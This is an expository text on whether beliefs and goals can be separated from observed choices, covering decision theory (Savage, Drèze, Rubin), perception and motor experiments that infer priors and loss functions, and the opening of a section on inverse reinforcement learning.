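Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, accepts that falsifiability is not a clear goal for the principle but regards active inference as falsifiable. Kearney also mentions researchers who doubt this because active inference's predictions differ too little from those of other theories. That complaint is separate from unfalsifiability, since a failed prediction shared by two theories counts against both, even though a successful one gives no reason to prefer either.

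Researchers have recently tried to distinguish active inference from its rivals, sometimes through *adversarial collaborations*, in which supporters of competing theories design experiments together. One rival is neurorepresentationalism, which also explains conscious experience with hierarchical generative models. Evidence that the brain has such models would support both theories, so a useful experiment has to test something they disagree about.

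Another rival, integrated information theory, starts from the properties of conscious experience and measures how far a system's parts work as a unified whole. Its assumptions are very different, but it can still be hard to tell the two theories apart using data. Kearney cites experiments on cultured neurons in which this measure of integration correlated strongly (0.88) with Bayesian surprise, the amount by which new input changes a network's beliefs. When the two quantities rise and fall together, a result that one theory predicts will often fit the other.

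These tests also require supporters of active inference to specify the generative model, including its preferences, before they see the results. If they could change the preferences afterwards, as vision researchers could change the prior for speed, a failed prediction would count only against the preferences they had first chosen.

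## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from goals

These tests require an agent's preferences to be specified in advance, but the past choices of an agent that minimizes expected loss don't show what its preferences are. An observer could have unlimited records of those choices, know the likelihood exactly and be sure that the agent never makes mistakes, and still be unable to separate its beliefs from its preferences.

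### Three doctors with the same records

Suppose that missing an illness costs w, while treating a healthy patient still costs 1. The test is the original one, positive for 80% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and the doctor's prior probability of illness is p. After a negative result, treating is at least as good as not treating if

0.2 p w ≥ 0.7 (1 − p), or p w / (1 − p) ≥ 3.5.

After a positive result, the same ratio only has to reach 0.375 for the doctor to treat. So a doctor treats everyone if the ratio is above 3.5, follows the test if it is between 0.375 and 3.5, and treats no one if it is below 0.375. The prior and the cost affect the choice only through this ratio, and doctors with very different priors and costs can have the same ratio.

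| Prior probability of illness | Cost of a missed illness | Ratio | Probability of illness after a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 4 | 0.07 |

All three doctors treat everyone. The first thinks a patient with a negative test is still more likely to be ill than healthy. The third is 93% sure the same patient is healthy, but treats because she considers a missed illness 16 times as bad as a needless prescription. Any prior strictly between 0 and 1 can produce this behavior if the doctor considers a missed illness bad enough compared with a needless prescription. A doctor who thinks one patient in a hundred is ill would have to consider it 396 times as bad.

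The same trade-off exists in every decision problem. Multiply the loss in each state by a positive number g(θ), and divide the prior by the same number:

L′(θ, a) = g(θ) L(θ, a) and π′(θ) = π(θ) / (g(θ) Z), where Z = Σ_θ π(θ)/g(θ).

Dividing by Z makes the new prior add up to 1. In the average risk of any rule δ, the two factors g(θ) cancel:

r′(π′, δ) = Σ_θ π′(θ) Σₓ P(x | θ) L′(θ, δ(x)) = r(π, δ) / Z.

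Every rule's average risk changes by the same factor, so the ranking of the rules does not change. The second doctor becomes the third if g is 4 for ill patients and 1 for healthy ones. Z is then 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625, the new prior probability of illness is 0.125/0.625 = 0.2, and the loss from a missed illness rises from 4 to 16.

Adding to the loss a term c(θ) that depends only on the state does not change choices either, because it raises every rule's average risk by the same amount, Σ π(θ)c(θ). One doctor may consider it a tragedy that a patient is ill at all, even if treatment works. Another may care only about prescribing correctly. Neither can change whether a patient arrives ill, so the two will prescribe alike.

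### Better tests and longer records

After observation x, the doctor compares the actions by

Σ_θ π(θ) P(x | θ) L(θ, a).

The likelihood multiplies the whole product that the observer is trying to split. Suppose the clinic buys a better test that detects 95% of ill patients and wrongly flags only 5% of healthy ones. A negative result is now 19 times as common among healthy patients as among ill ones, so treating after it requires a ratio of at least 19. All three doctors stop treating patients who test negative, and they do so on the same day.

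With many tests of different quality, an observer could discover that the ratio is exactly 4, since the doctors treat after a negative result only if that result is at most four times as common among healthy patients as among sick ones. No further test would show how much of the 4 comes from the prior. Repeating tests on one patient doesn't help, because the first and third doctors take the same action after every result, even though the first doctor's odds that the patient is ill stay 16 times the third's.

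A longer record helps only if the observer adds an assumption, for instance that an experienced doctor knows how many patients are really ill.

### Savage's convention

Savage's theory seems to contradict this, since it derives a unique probability from a person's choices. In his framework, an *act* f gives an outcome f(s) in each state s. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they rank acts by expected utility, Σ p(s) u(f(s)), and the axioms appear to allow only one probability p.

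Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows in one line why this p is not unique after all. Take any other probabilities q that are positive in the same states. Then

Σ p(s) u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) [p(s)/q(s)] u(f(s)).

The right-hand side is also an expected utility, for a person with beliefs q and a *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the same outcome is worth more in one state than in another. The two sides are equal for every act, so no choice can be evidence for one description over the other.

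Two of Savage's axioms restrict how the value of an outcome can vary between states, but they do not exclude the second description. One requires a person to rank outcomes in the same order in every state. The other requires that the size of the prize not affect which of two events they would rather bet on. These axioms exclude someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain but has the opposite preference in the sun. They allow someone who always prefers more money to less but values every dollar twice as much when it rains. If this person thinks the chance of rain is 1/3, they will be indifferent between winning a sum of money if it rains and winning the same sum if it doesn't. Savage's method then assigns them a belief of 1/2 in rain.

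There may be no natural description to choose, as the statisticians and philosophers Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 using currencies. In Baccelli's version, a euro will be worth one dollar if a certain law passes and two dollars if it fails. A person who cares only about the amount of money is indifferent between winning a dollar if the law passes and winning a dollar if it fails. An analyst who assumes that a dollar has the same value either way concludes that the law has a 1/2 chance of passing.

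An analyst who assumes this about the euro instead concludes that the person gives the law a 1/3 chance of passing. A euro paid if the law fails buys two dollars, so the person values it twice as much as a euro paid if the law passes. The person's preferences are the same in both analyses and satisfy Savage's axioms in either currency.

Savage gets a single probability by stipulating that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, calls this a convention that "lacks choice-theoretic meaning", since the axioms don't imply it and no choice in Savage's framework could refute it. Even if people have definite beliefs and satisfy all the axioms, their choices can't show whether the probabilities Savage's theory assigns them match those beliefs. The convention is often reasonable for small bets on events that don't affect the bettor,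 but much less so for a bet on one's own illness, since money might be worth far more or far less in illness than in good health.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had tried in the 1920s to start from an "ethically neutral" event, one the person doesn't care about either way. Baccelli objects that people who only observe choices can't establish that an event is neutral in the necessary sense. They have to assume it, and that assumption plays the same role as Savage's convention.

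### Weights that need not be probabilities

The statistician Herman Rubin accepted the ambiguity. In *A Weak System of Axioms for "Rational" Behavior* (1987), he tried to assume as little as possible about rational choice. According to Wechsler's *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (1991), Rubin was looking for a consistent alternative to Bayesian behavior but ended up with Bayesian behavior without a separate prior.

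Rubin starts from a rule that selects the acceptable options from any set, and he lets the person randomize among options. His axioms require, for example, that removing options the person wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the choice. They also require that if chance decides which of several problems the person will face, the person should solve each one as if it were the only one. These axioms yield a utility function for each state taken alone. With a further axiom, equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities in each state.

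The weights in this sum don't have to be probabilities. Choices about patients who are known to be ill show that the doctor prefers treating them, but not how strong this preference is compared with one about healthy patients. If we multiply the utilities for ill patients by 4, we can divide their weight by 4 and keep the same total. All three doctors give a missed illness four times the weight of a needless treatment. Rubin argues that they can be good Bayesians without anyone, including themselves, splitting the 4 into what they believe and how bad they consider each mistake.

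In the complete class theorem, too, the weights from the separating plane determine a prior only because the theorem takes the loss as given, so that a loss of 1 is equally bad in every state. If the units of loss can differ from state to state, the same weights fit many priors.

Rubin compared the problem to making decisions for a group. A committee might have one member who speaks for ill patients and one who speaks for healthy ones. An outsider can work out from the committee's policy that it gives the first member's complaints four times the weight of the second's. This might be because the first member has more votes, or because the first member suffers more from each mistake. Without a way to compare one person's suffering with another's, the outsider can't tell which from the policy.

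### Hypothetical choices and stated beliefs

An analyst needs something besides a person's actual choices to separate beliefs from utilities. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds to the person's actual preferences those they would have if the states had specified probabilities, and requires the two sets of preferences to be consistent.

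In the clinic, the analyst could ask each doctor what they would do if exactly half of the patients were ill. With p = 0.5, the ratio p w / (1 − p) equals w. By asking about a range of imaginary tests, the analyst would find that w is 1, 4 and 16 for the three doctors, and could then work out their real priors from their actual choices.

The answers are useful only if the doctors can set aside their own beliefs. Suppose one doctor can't, and keeps deciding with a ratio of 4 whatever prior the question specifies. If the analyst asks about a prior of 0.5, the doctor seems to have a cost of 4 and a real prior of 0.5. If the analyst asks about 0.2, the doctor seems to have a cost of 16 and a real prior of 0.2. So the method returns whatever prior the analyst chose. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* makes a general objection of this kind, that the 1983 system doesn't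 guarantee unique beliefs because it depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability.

*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) uses a richer set of choices, between imagined lotteries that decide both the state and the prize. A person might compare a one-in-five chance of being ill and untreated with a four-in-five chance of being healthy and taking a needless drug. Someone who finds these equally bad considers untreated illness four times as bad as taking a needless drug. If the person's imagined and real preferences rank the prizes within each state the same way, together they determine a probability for the states that matter. But no lottery can decide whether an existing patient is ill, so nobody can actually offer these choices, and the analyst has to trust people's answers about what they would choose.

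Asking people what they believe would be simpler, but many economists want to learn about beliefs from choices because people lose nothing by misstating their beliefs. A doctor, for example, may report a high probability of illness to justify a habit. Baccelli quotes the decision theorist Robert Nau, who disagrees with these economists and thinks that true probability makes sense only as a basic notion, which we learn about from "unsubstantiated verbal reports". On that view, the Kenyan researchers used the only method available when they asked health workers how common malaria was.

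An analyst might also offer stakes of known value, such as a choice between $10 if the next patient is ill and $10 if the patient is healthy. The first doctor would bet on illness and the third on health, provided that $10 is worth the same to them in both cases. This proviso is Savage's convention on a smaller scale, and it is more plausible here because a doctor can spend the $10 on the same things whether a stranger is ill or well. The bet would reveal little about the beliefs of a patient betting on their own diagnosis, because being ill could change how much $10 is worth to them.

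### People who can influence the state

The economist Jacques Drèze looked for a solution in real choices, starting with his 1958 dissertation. When we moved a factor from the loss to the prior, the constant Z was the same for all rules because the doctor couldn't affect who was ill. If the probabilities of the states depend on the action, Z does too, and moving the factor can change which action is best.

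Drèze later illustrated this with a sailor who plans to sail from Bermuda to the Azores as a storm builds. The sailor may meet no storm, a storm that causes minor damage, or one that breaks the mast. Bets on these outcomes reveal only the products of their probabilities and utilities. But the sailor can also take a volunteer crew, which shifts probability from a broken mast to minor damage.

Suppose a contract pays $3,000 after a broken mast or $1,000 after minor damage. An observer offers the sailor two coin tosses:

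- heads, sail alone with the contract; tails, sail with the crew and no contract
- heads, sail alone without the contract; tails, sail with the crew and the contract

If the sailor is indifferent, the contract must add the same expected utility with or without the crew. Because the crew shifts probability from a broken mast to minor damage, $3,000 after a broken mast must be worth as much to the sailor as $1,000 after minor damage. The observer can then use ordinary bets with these two equally valued stakes to find the odds. For example, if the sailor, when sailing alone, is indifferent between $3,000 after a broken mast and a one-in-four chance of $1,000 after minor damage, the sailor thinks minor damage is four times as likely as a broken mast.

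The crew has no effect on the storm's path, so this doesn't yet reveal how probable the sailor thinks a storm is. To find that probability, Drèze uses the next day's forecast and takes the probability of each possible report from the weather office. An outside figure like this also helps with the doctors, where a test alone did not. The three doctors expect 70%, 55% and 40% of their tests to come back positive. If a doctor accepts the clinic's statistic that 55% of tests come back positive, and also accepts the published error rates, the doctor's prior must be 0.5. The observer has inferred one belief by assuming that the doctor holds another, which came from an outside source.

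Baccelli shows that choices identify a person's beliefs only if the probability distributions the person can bring about vary in as many independent ways as there are states. In one of his examples, a person can bring about three different distributions over three states, but the third state is three times as probable as the first in all of them. The same choices would fit a person who always considers these two states equally probable and values outcomes in the third state three times as much relative to the first. Choices can't reveal the odds between the two states because nothing the person does changes those odds. Drèze and Aldo Rustichini similarly conclude in their survey that partial influence over the states only partly identifies beliefs and values, and they suggest using hypothetical preferences to identify the rest.

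The action must also not affect the value of money in each state. If the sailor had to pay the crew after a broken mast, $3,000 might be worth more with a crew than without one, and the coin tosses would no longer show what they seemed to. Baccelli notes that if utility can depend on both the state and the act, the original problem returns for each act separately. In other work, Baccelli (2019) concludes that influence over the state is not, in general, enough to identify beliefs. Drèze describes a central condition of his own theorems as "unlikely to be verified in many (most!) situations".

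In Drèze's original model, the observer doesn't see what people do to influence the state. Karni explains that the evidence of influence is a preference for finding out early. A sailor who knows before the voyage whether the contract is valid can decide how carefully to protect the mast, and so may pay to know. But Baccelli points out that an optimist with no influence could make the same choices by judging each bet according to the most favorable of several priors, so the observer may mistake optimism for influence.

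When people use several priors, their beliefs are in one respect easier to infer from their choices than those of ordinary expected utility maximizers. A cautious person who judges each bet by its worst case uses different probabilities for different bets, and Baccelli shows that this variation can reveal the whole set of priors, under the same assumptions that Drèze's method needs. But a wide set may reflect caution as well as doubt about the facts, so it isn't clear that the observer has found only beliefs. The observer still can't separate beliefs from goals when someone has a single prior and can't influence the state.

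### Goals written as priors

In this example, Friston and colleagues' proposal to replace losses with priors amounts to picking one row of the doctors' table. If we multiply each doctor's prior for a state by the loss from an error in that state, then scale the results to sum to 1, we get 0.8 for illness and 0.2 for health in all three cases. Used as a prior with equal losses, these numbers reproduce the behavior of all three doctors, but they match only the first doctor's beliefs. The third doctor thinks that 20% of patients are ill, so in that case the 0.8 combines a low probability of illness with a high loss for missing it.

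As with Savage's convention, the ambiguity disappears only from the notation. Champion and colleagues instead recommend keeping a forecast separate from a target distribution. Modelers who do this can represent the difference between the first doctor and the third, but they then need evidence to decide which of the two distributions should contain the 4.

### When the difference shows

The ratio of 4 is enough to predict what the three doctors will do in the same clinic, even if the clinic changes its tests. It is also enough when a change multiplies all three doctors' ratios by the same factor. News that doubles the odds each doctor gives to illness raises all the ratios to 8, and a drug that halves the harm of a missed illness lowers them all from 4 to 2, so all three doctors start following the original test.

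The doctors start to choose differently from each other when something completely replaces their beliefs or the losses they assign to errors. Suppose they move to a district where they learn that 20% of patients are ill. Or suppose they stay, but a manager pays them for each correct decision and they come to care only about the pay, so that both errors have a loss of 1.

| Doctor | After learning that 20% are ill | When both errors cost 1 |
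|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.8, cost 1 | treats no one | treats everyone |
| Prior 0.5, cost 4 | follows the test | follows the test |
| Prior 0.2, cost 16 | treats everyone | treats no one |

An observer who described all three doctors as having a prior of 0.8 and equal losses would be right about the first doctor in both situations and wrong about the other two doctors. Experimenters make the same kind of change when they set the probabilities or payoffs in a laboratory study.

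Separating beliefs from goals also matters when we want to use only one of them, as when engineers try to infer a person's reward function without copying the person's mistaken beliefs. Drèze mentions the common view that medical decisions should reflect the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utilities. Suppose a patient considers a missed illness four times as bad as a needless treatment. The first doctor's prior then gives a ratio of 16, so the patient should take the drug whatever the test shows. The third doctor's prior gives a ratio of 1, so the patient should follow the test. The two doctors have identical records, but they should give the patient different advice after a negative result.

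Karni describes a similar risk for insurers. An insurance policy has to be attractive enough to buy and still give the customer a reason to avoid accidents. An insurer may describe the customer's present preferences correctly but with the wrong combination of beliefs and utilities. Because the customer can affect the chance of an accident, that description may no longer match their preferences when new information arrives and the policy has to change. The insurer could then offer a new policy that the customer gladly accepts but that no longer gives them enough reason to be careful.

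## Experiments that try to measure priors and losses separately

Researchers who study perception and movement can control much of what an observer of the three doctors could only guess. They can teach people a prior through practice by choosing where targets appear, largely determine the likelihood by choosing how blurred or scattered the evidence is, and try to set the loss by awarding points or money. If they know two of these three, they can try to infer the third from people's responses.

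Their tasks also tend to produce more informative responses than a choice between two treatments. Someone pointing at a target can miss by any distance in either direction, and the size of the miss helps to show what the person expected and which errors they were trying to avoid.

### The loss behind a pointing movement

Suppose a cursor shows people where their hidden hand is, but a computer shifts it 10 mm to the right on a random 30% of movements. People who want to hit the target as often as possible should ignore the shifts and accept missing 30% of the time. People who want to minimize their average squared error should aim 3 mm to the left. More generally, if the loss is the size of the error raised to a power α, the best distance c to aim to the left minimizes

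0.7 c^α + 0.3 (10 − c)^α.

For α = 1.7, this distance is 2.3 mm, so a researcher can work out α from where people aim. The method relies on lopsided shifts, because if the computer shifted the cursor left and right equally often, and usually didn't shift it at all, aiming straight at the target would be best under all of these losses.

In 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert used lopsided errors to infer the loss that people minimize when they point. A loss proportional to the error raised to a power of about 1.7 described the behavior well, and so did an "inverted Gaussian", which rises with small errors and levels off for large ones. Both penalize large misses less than squared error does. In *Do cost functions for tracking error generalize across tasks with different noise levels?*, Sensinger and Aleman-Zapata found a similar exponent of 1.69 (interquartile range 1.53 to 1.78) in a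 tracking task with much larger errors.

This inference assumes that people have learned how often the shifts occur. Someone who aims 2.3 mm to the left might have a loss with an exponent of 1.7 and know that 30% of movements are shifted. They might instead be minimizing squared error and believe that only 23% are shifted. Long practice makes such a mistake less likely, which is one reason these experiments often last for hundreds or thousands of trials.

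### Whether payment sets the loss

Experimenters who pay people for hitting a target might assume that those people want to maximize hits. Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, with three groups of ten people who each made 2,000 reaches. The computer shifted the cursor by varying amounts, and the average shift differed from the most common one. People therefore had to correct for the average shift to minimize squared error, but for the most common shift to maximize hits.

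All three groups saw their errors on some trials. On the trials with the clearest view of the cursor, one group was also rewarded for each hit with 2 Canadian cents, a pleasant sound and a target that doubled in size. These rewards made no detectable difference. When people couldn't see the cursor and had to rely on what they had learned, their average correction was within about 1 mm of the 10 mm that minimizes squared error. The paid group kept correcting for the average shift even though this made them miss repeatedly.

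In a second experiment, people who learned only whether they had hit the target, not how far they had missed, did maximize hits. People were therefore able to follow the payoff, but others who could see their errors did not. A researcher who assumed that the payment determined people's loss function would have wrongly concluded from the first experiment that they were mistaken about which shift was most common.

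Payoffs and feedback do shape behavior in other tasks. Cashaback and colleagues mention experiments by Julia Trommershäuser and others in which people reached quickly for a target that overlapped with a penalty area, and learned to aim where they would earn the most. In *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012) changed the formula that set how large an error people saw each time they tried to time an interval. Under the new formula, the matching loss best explained the responses of four of the six people, and the loss that matched the old formula best explained nobody's. Feedback can therefore set the loss, but researchers need to check that it has. The priors that the researchers inferred also agreed closely with a smoothed version of the distribution of intervals they had used.

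### Predicting behavior when one ingredient changes

Even people who respond almost optimally may not be combining a prior with a likelihood. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, show that a process that barely resembles Bayesian decision theory can also come close to the optimum. For instance, with enough feedback, people could memorize a good response for each type of trial.

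Maloney and Mamassian propose stricter tests, which they call *transfer criteria*. The experimenter changes one ingredient and observes what people do before they can learn a new response from feedback. In the cursor example, suppose someone has learned to aim 3 mm to the left, and the experimenter announces that from now on only hits will count. A person who knows how often the shifts occur should immediately aim straight at the target, whereas a person who has only memorized "3 mm to the left" will keep doing that until they have missed often enough to learn a new response.

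If the person doesn't switch, though, the experimenter can't be sure why. The person may know all about the shifts and still care about squared error, as the paid group in Cashaback and colleagues' experiment seemed to. Changing the noise or the prior avoids this problem, because people can keep the same goal.

*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people first learned a prior for the position of a target, with cues that were sometimes precise and sometimes noisy. After 400 trials the prior changed, and for the next 200 trials people saw only one of the two kinds of cue. When the other kind returned, without feedback, they immediately relied on it to a different extent than they had under the old prior. They had never practiced using that kind of cue with the new prior, so a memorized table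 of responses would not have contained the combination.

A prior can also carry over to a different kind of question. In 2013, Neil Houlsby and colleagues asked people to judge faces in two tasks. In one, they chose the more familiar-looking face, and in the other, they picked the odd one out. The researchers used each person's answers in one task to reconstruct their mental model of which faces are common, then used that model to predict their answers in the other. The models differed a lot between people but were similar across tasks for the same person. If an analyst had merely adjusted a prior to fit the first set of answers, there would be no reason to expect it to predict the second.

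### A test that the Bayesian model failed

Kiryakova and colleagues then ran a harder transfer test. On each trial, the 26 participants looked for a hidden octopus on a screen. Eight dots, described as its tentacles, were scattered around its true position. White octopuses tended to be on one side of the screen and black ones on the other, and one color stayed closer to its usual spot than the other. After every guess, participants saw where the octopus had been.

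An ideal observer takes a weighted average of the center of the dots and the usual position. The weight on the dots is

P / (P + D/8),

where P is the variance of the octopus's position and D is the variance of the dots. For the color that moved around more, P is 2.5² (in percent of the screen's width). The standard deviation of the dots was 0.6, 3 or 6, so the ideal weights are 0.99, 0.85 and 0.58. For the first three of five blocks, people saw only the two tighter arrangements of dots. The widest arrangement appeared in the fourth block, and a Bayesian should at once have trusted it less than the middle one.

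People did not give significantly less weight to the widest arrangement than to the middle one (p = 0.103). With only 26 people, there could be a real difference that was too small to detect. The larger failure is that people trusted both arrangements far more than they should have, even in the last block.

Ignorance of the prior is unlikely to explain these results, because the experiment also included trials without any dots. On those trials people searched in nearly the right places, and their guesses were spread almost exactly as widely as the octopus's real positions. An ideal observer would have chosen the middle of the range every time, so this is also suboptimal. A defender of the Bayesian model could still suppose that people overestimated the dots' accuracy, but people would have had to keep that belief despite seeing how scattered the dots were and getting feedback on 1,500 trials.

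The results didn't fit a memorized table well either, since people's trust in the widest arrangement didn't fall with practice. In a second experiment, Kiryakova and colleagues told 12 new people that one octopus tended to stay in a particular area while the other moved around. These people trusted the widest arrangement less than the middle one (p = 0.034), though still too much. A model in which people weigh the dots only by how imprecisely they themselves use them explained much of the remaining error.

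Other studies have found that people perform below the optimum under controlled conditions. In *Are we really Bayesian?*, Lin, Do and colleagues trained people on hidden targets in two further studies and again found that they transferred their knowledge less well than an ideal observer would. In *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, Stengård and van den Berg (2019) had people search for a tilted ellipse among distractors and limited how far the model could adapt to the data. Accuracy was 18.1% below the optimum on average.

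### Simulated people with known priors

Researchers can test a method for estimating priors by simulating a person with a known prior and checking whether an analyst would recover it from the responses alone. They can't check the estimate for a real person this way, because a real person's prior can't be observed directly.

*A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* (Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, 2014) did this for two well-known tasks. Acerbi and colleagues note that the trade-off that made the three doctors indistinguishable extends to the likelihood, so an analyst has to restrict the possible shapes of at least some of the model's components.

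In the first task, people reproduce time intervals. The simulated person had learned that intervals lasted between 494 and 847 ms in one condition and between 847 and 1,200 ms in another. The analyst assumed that the person knew how noisy their own senses were, and that only the prior differed between conditions. The analyst had to infer everything else, including the loss.

With 500 trials in each condition, the analyst usually got the average of the prior right but made the prior too narrow. The cause was a confusion between noise in the senses and noise in the hand. If all errors are normally distributed, these two people respond in the same way:

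| | Spread of the prior | Sensory error | Error in the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 100 ms | 50 ms | 40 ms |
| Second person | 50 ms | 25 ms | 53 ms |

Both observers give a weight of 0.8 to what they perceive and 0.2 to the average interval, and their responses have the same spread, about 57 ms. An analyst who attributes too much of that spread to hand movement will overestimate the precision of the senses, and will then need a narrow prior to explain why responses are drawn toward the average.

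Acerbi and colleagues compared several ways of improving the experiment. Measuring the error in the hand separately had a 79% chance of giving the most accurate prior. The chance was 13% for running 1,000 trials in a single condition, 6% for the original design, and 2% for giving feedback that encouraged people to care only about nearly exact answers. The width of the loss was hard to infer in any case, and mistakes about it distorted the inferred prior more when the true loss was narrow.

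Their second task was judging speed. Critics had objected that researchers chose a prior for slow speeds to fit the illusion it was supposed to explain. The simulated person had such a prior and saw moving objects at high and low contrast. The analyst recovered the prior well, even without assuming that the person knew how noisy their senses were. This shows that an experiment could detect a prior for slow speeds if the rest of the model is right, but it doesn't show that real people have one.

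### Undershooting from the prior or from the cost

People who throw a bean bag at a target often throw short. They may expect targets to be closer than they are, or they may want to save effort. In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) study when an analyst can tell these explanations apart. Finding the best action is slow for most losses, so they train a neural network to approximate it for a wide range of priors, losses and noise levels. An analyst can then try thousands of combinations in seconds and see which fit a person's throws.

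For one kind of effort cost, they also derive the best throw exactly. Let s be the target's distance and r the distance thrown. The loss is

β (r − s)² + (1 − β) r²,

so effort doesn't matter if β is 1, and matters more as β falls. If m is the distance the person perceives and μ is the center of their prior, the distance they should aim for is

a = c β μ^w m^(1−w), with w = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

Here σ measures the noise in perception and τ the width of the prior, both on a logarithmic scale, and c is a correction that doesn't depend on β or μ. When perception is noisier, w is larger and the prior matters more.

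With a single level of noise, w is the same for every throw, so an analyst can estimate only the product β μ^w from the throws. The analyst can't distinguish a person who expects fairly distant targets and saves effort from one who expects closer targets and doesn't mind the effort. A second level of noise changes w but not β or μ. The table gives the value of β μ^w for two people whose priors have the same width.

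| | Effort matters (β = 0.9), prior centered on 1.5 | Effort doesn't matter (β = 1), prior centered on 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Low noise (w = 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| High noise (w = 0.5) | 1.10 | 0.94 |

The two people throw alike when they see the target clearly, but the second throws about 15% shorter than the first when they see it poorly.

Straub and colleagues simulated a person with the values in the middle column. With 45 throws at each of the two noise levels, the analyst estimated both the prior and the effort cost precisely. With 90 throws at only one level, both estimates were less certain, and an error in one could offset an error in the other. Xue-Xin Wei and Michael Hahn also proposed in 2024 that varying the conditions could separate the two.

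Straub and colleagues simulated 100 people making 60 throws each at a single noise level to see how large the errors can be. The true centers of the simulated people's priors ranged from 2 to 5.

| What the analyst had to infer about the loss | Mean squared error for the prior's center |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it was squared error | 0.10 |
| How much worse overshooting is than undershooting | 0.34 |
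| How much effort matters | 0.77 |

When the analyst didn't know the effort cost, the estimates of the prior were no better than always guessing 3.5, the middle of the range, which would give an average error of 0.75. Telling the analyst either the true prior or the true cost made the estimate of the other more accurate. In all of these tests the analyst already knew the noise in perception. Straub and colleagues recommend measuring this noise in advance because it is hard to separate from the width of the prior.

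They also fitted the model to real people. One person who threw bean bags tended to overshoot near targets and undershoot far ones. Whichever loss the researchers assumed, the inferred prior was centered close to the real average distance of 2.15 m. For a person who had to produce forces of a given strength, the inferred prior varied greatly with the assumed loss. A loss that included effort fitted that person best, but only among the losses the researchers chose to compare. Niehues (2025) continues this work by inferring each person's belief and cost function in several tasks and comparing the beliefs with the real range of stimuli.

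### The assumption that separates them

A second noise level helps here, even though a better test didn't help to tell the three doctors apart, because Straub and colleagues restrict the form of the loss. They assume that one formula, with a single β, applies to targets at every distance, while the doctors' losses could differ freely between ill and healthy patients.

Without that restriction, changing the noise doesn't help with bean bags either. Suppose that one person cares about squared error in meters, and another about squared error as a fraction of the target's distance. The second person's loss is the first person's divided by s². Multiplying the prior by s² exactly cancels this. For the bell-shaped priors on a logarithmic scale that Straub and colleagues use, the multiplication keeps the width the same and moves the center by a factor of

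exp(2τ²).

If the priors have width τ = 0.2, a person who cares about errors in meters and has a prior centered on 1.5 m throws exactly like a person who cares about percentage errors and has a prior centered on 1.62 m, at every level of noise. If τ is 0.5, the second person's prior would have to be centered on 2.47 m.

Acerbi and colleagues similarly restrict the loss by assuming that it depends only on the difference between the estimate and the truth, measured on the person's internal scale. This kind of assumption is often reasonable in a laboratory, where the experimenter can award the same points for near and far targets and check whether people respond to a change in the scoring. But people may also care about things the experimenter didn't mention. In *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction*, people whose only stated goal was to end up close to the target also seemed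 to avoid the effort of correcting a movement.

For the doctors, the corresponding assumption would specify how bad a missed illness is compared with a needless treatment, which is what the observer wants to find out. The observer also can't safely assume that experience has taught the doctors how common the illness is. A doctor often doesn't learn whether an untreated patient was ill, and patients who recover at home may never return to the clinic.

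Outside the laboratory, whatever changes the noise may also change other things. Fog makes it harder for drivers to judge speed, and can also make them more afraid of a crash. An analyst who assumed that only the noise had changed would attribute some of the effect of that fear to the drivers' beliefs about speed.

The methods also assume that people make the best use of what they know. Suppose someone in the octopus experiment gives the middle arrangement of dots a weight of 0.95 when the ideal is 0.85. An analyst who assumes this weight is optimal will infer that the person expects the octopus's position to have a standard deviation of 4.6% of the screen's width, although the true figure is 2.5%. Kiryakova and colleagues could detect such a mistake because they also ran trials without dots.

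Some activities outside the laboratory come close to meeting these conditions. In darts, the board fixes the points, a researcher can measure how much a player's throws scatter, and an experienced player has seen thousands of their own throws land. The researcher would still have to assume that the player wants to score points rather than, say, impress the audience with a difficult shot.

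## Inferring the goals of agents whose beliefs or rationality are unknown

A researcher who watches a darts player knows how many points each throw scores. Engineers who want a car to drive as people do have no such score to work from, because drivers trade speed against safety and comfort in ways nobody can write down. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is an attempt to recover these trade-offs from behavior. It is a search for the reward function behind a given policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward.

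Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares it with an older line of research in economics. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million trips how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%.

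Engineers who only want to reproduce these trips can copy the behavior directly. A reward function is more useful when circumstances change, because engineers can use it to work out what travelers would want in a situation nobody has recorded. But this works only if they have found the right reward function, not just one that fits the recorded trips.

### Rational agents in a known world

Goals are easiest to infer when the agent is rational and both it and the observer understand its surroundings. The agent can see its current situation, called the state. Each action brings an immediate reward and leads to a new state. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its size, where the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

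An agent that always takes its best action reveals little about its rewards, since even a constant reward would explain its behavior. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) therefore studies agents that choose partly at random but take better actions more often. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ sets the amount of randomness. An observer can then infer how much better one action is than another from how often the agent takes each.

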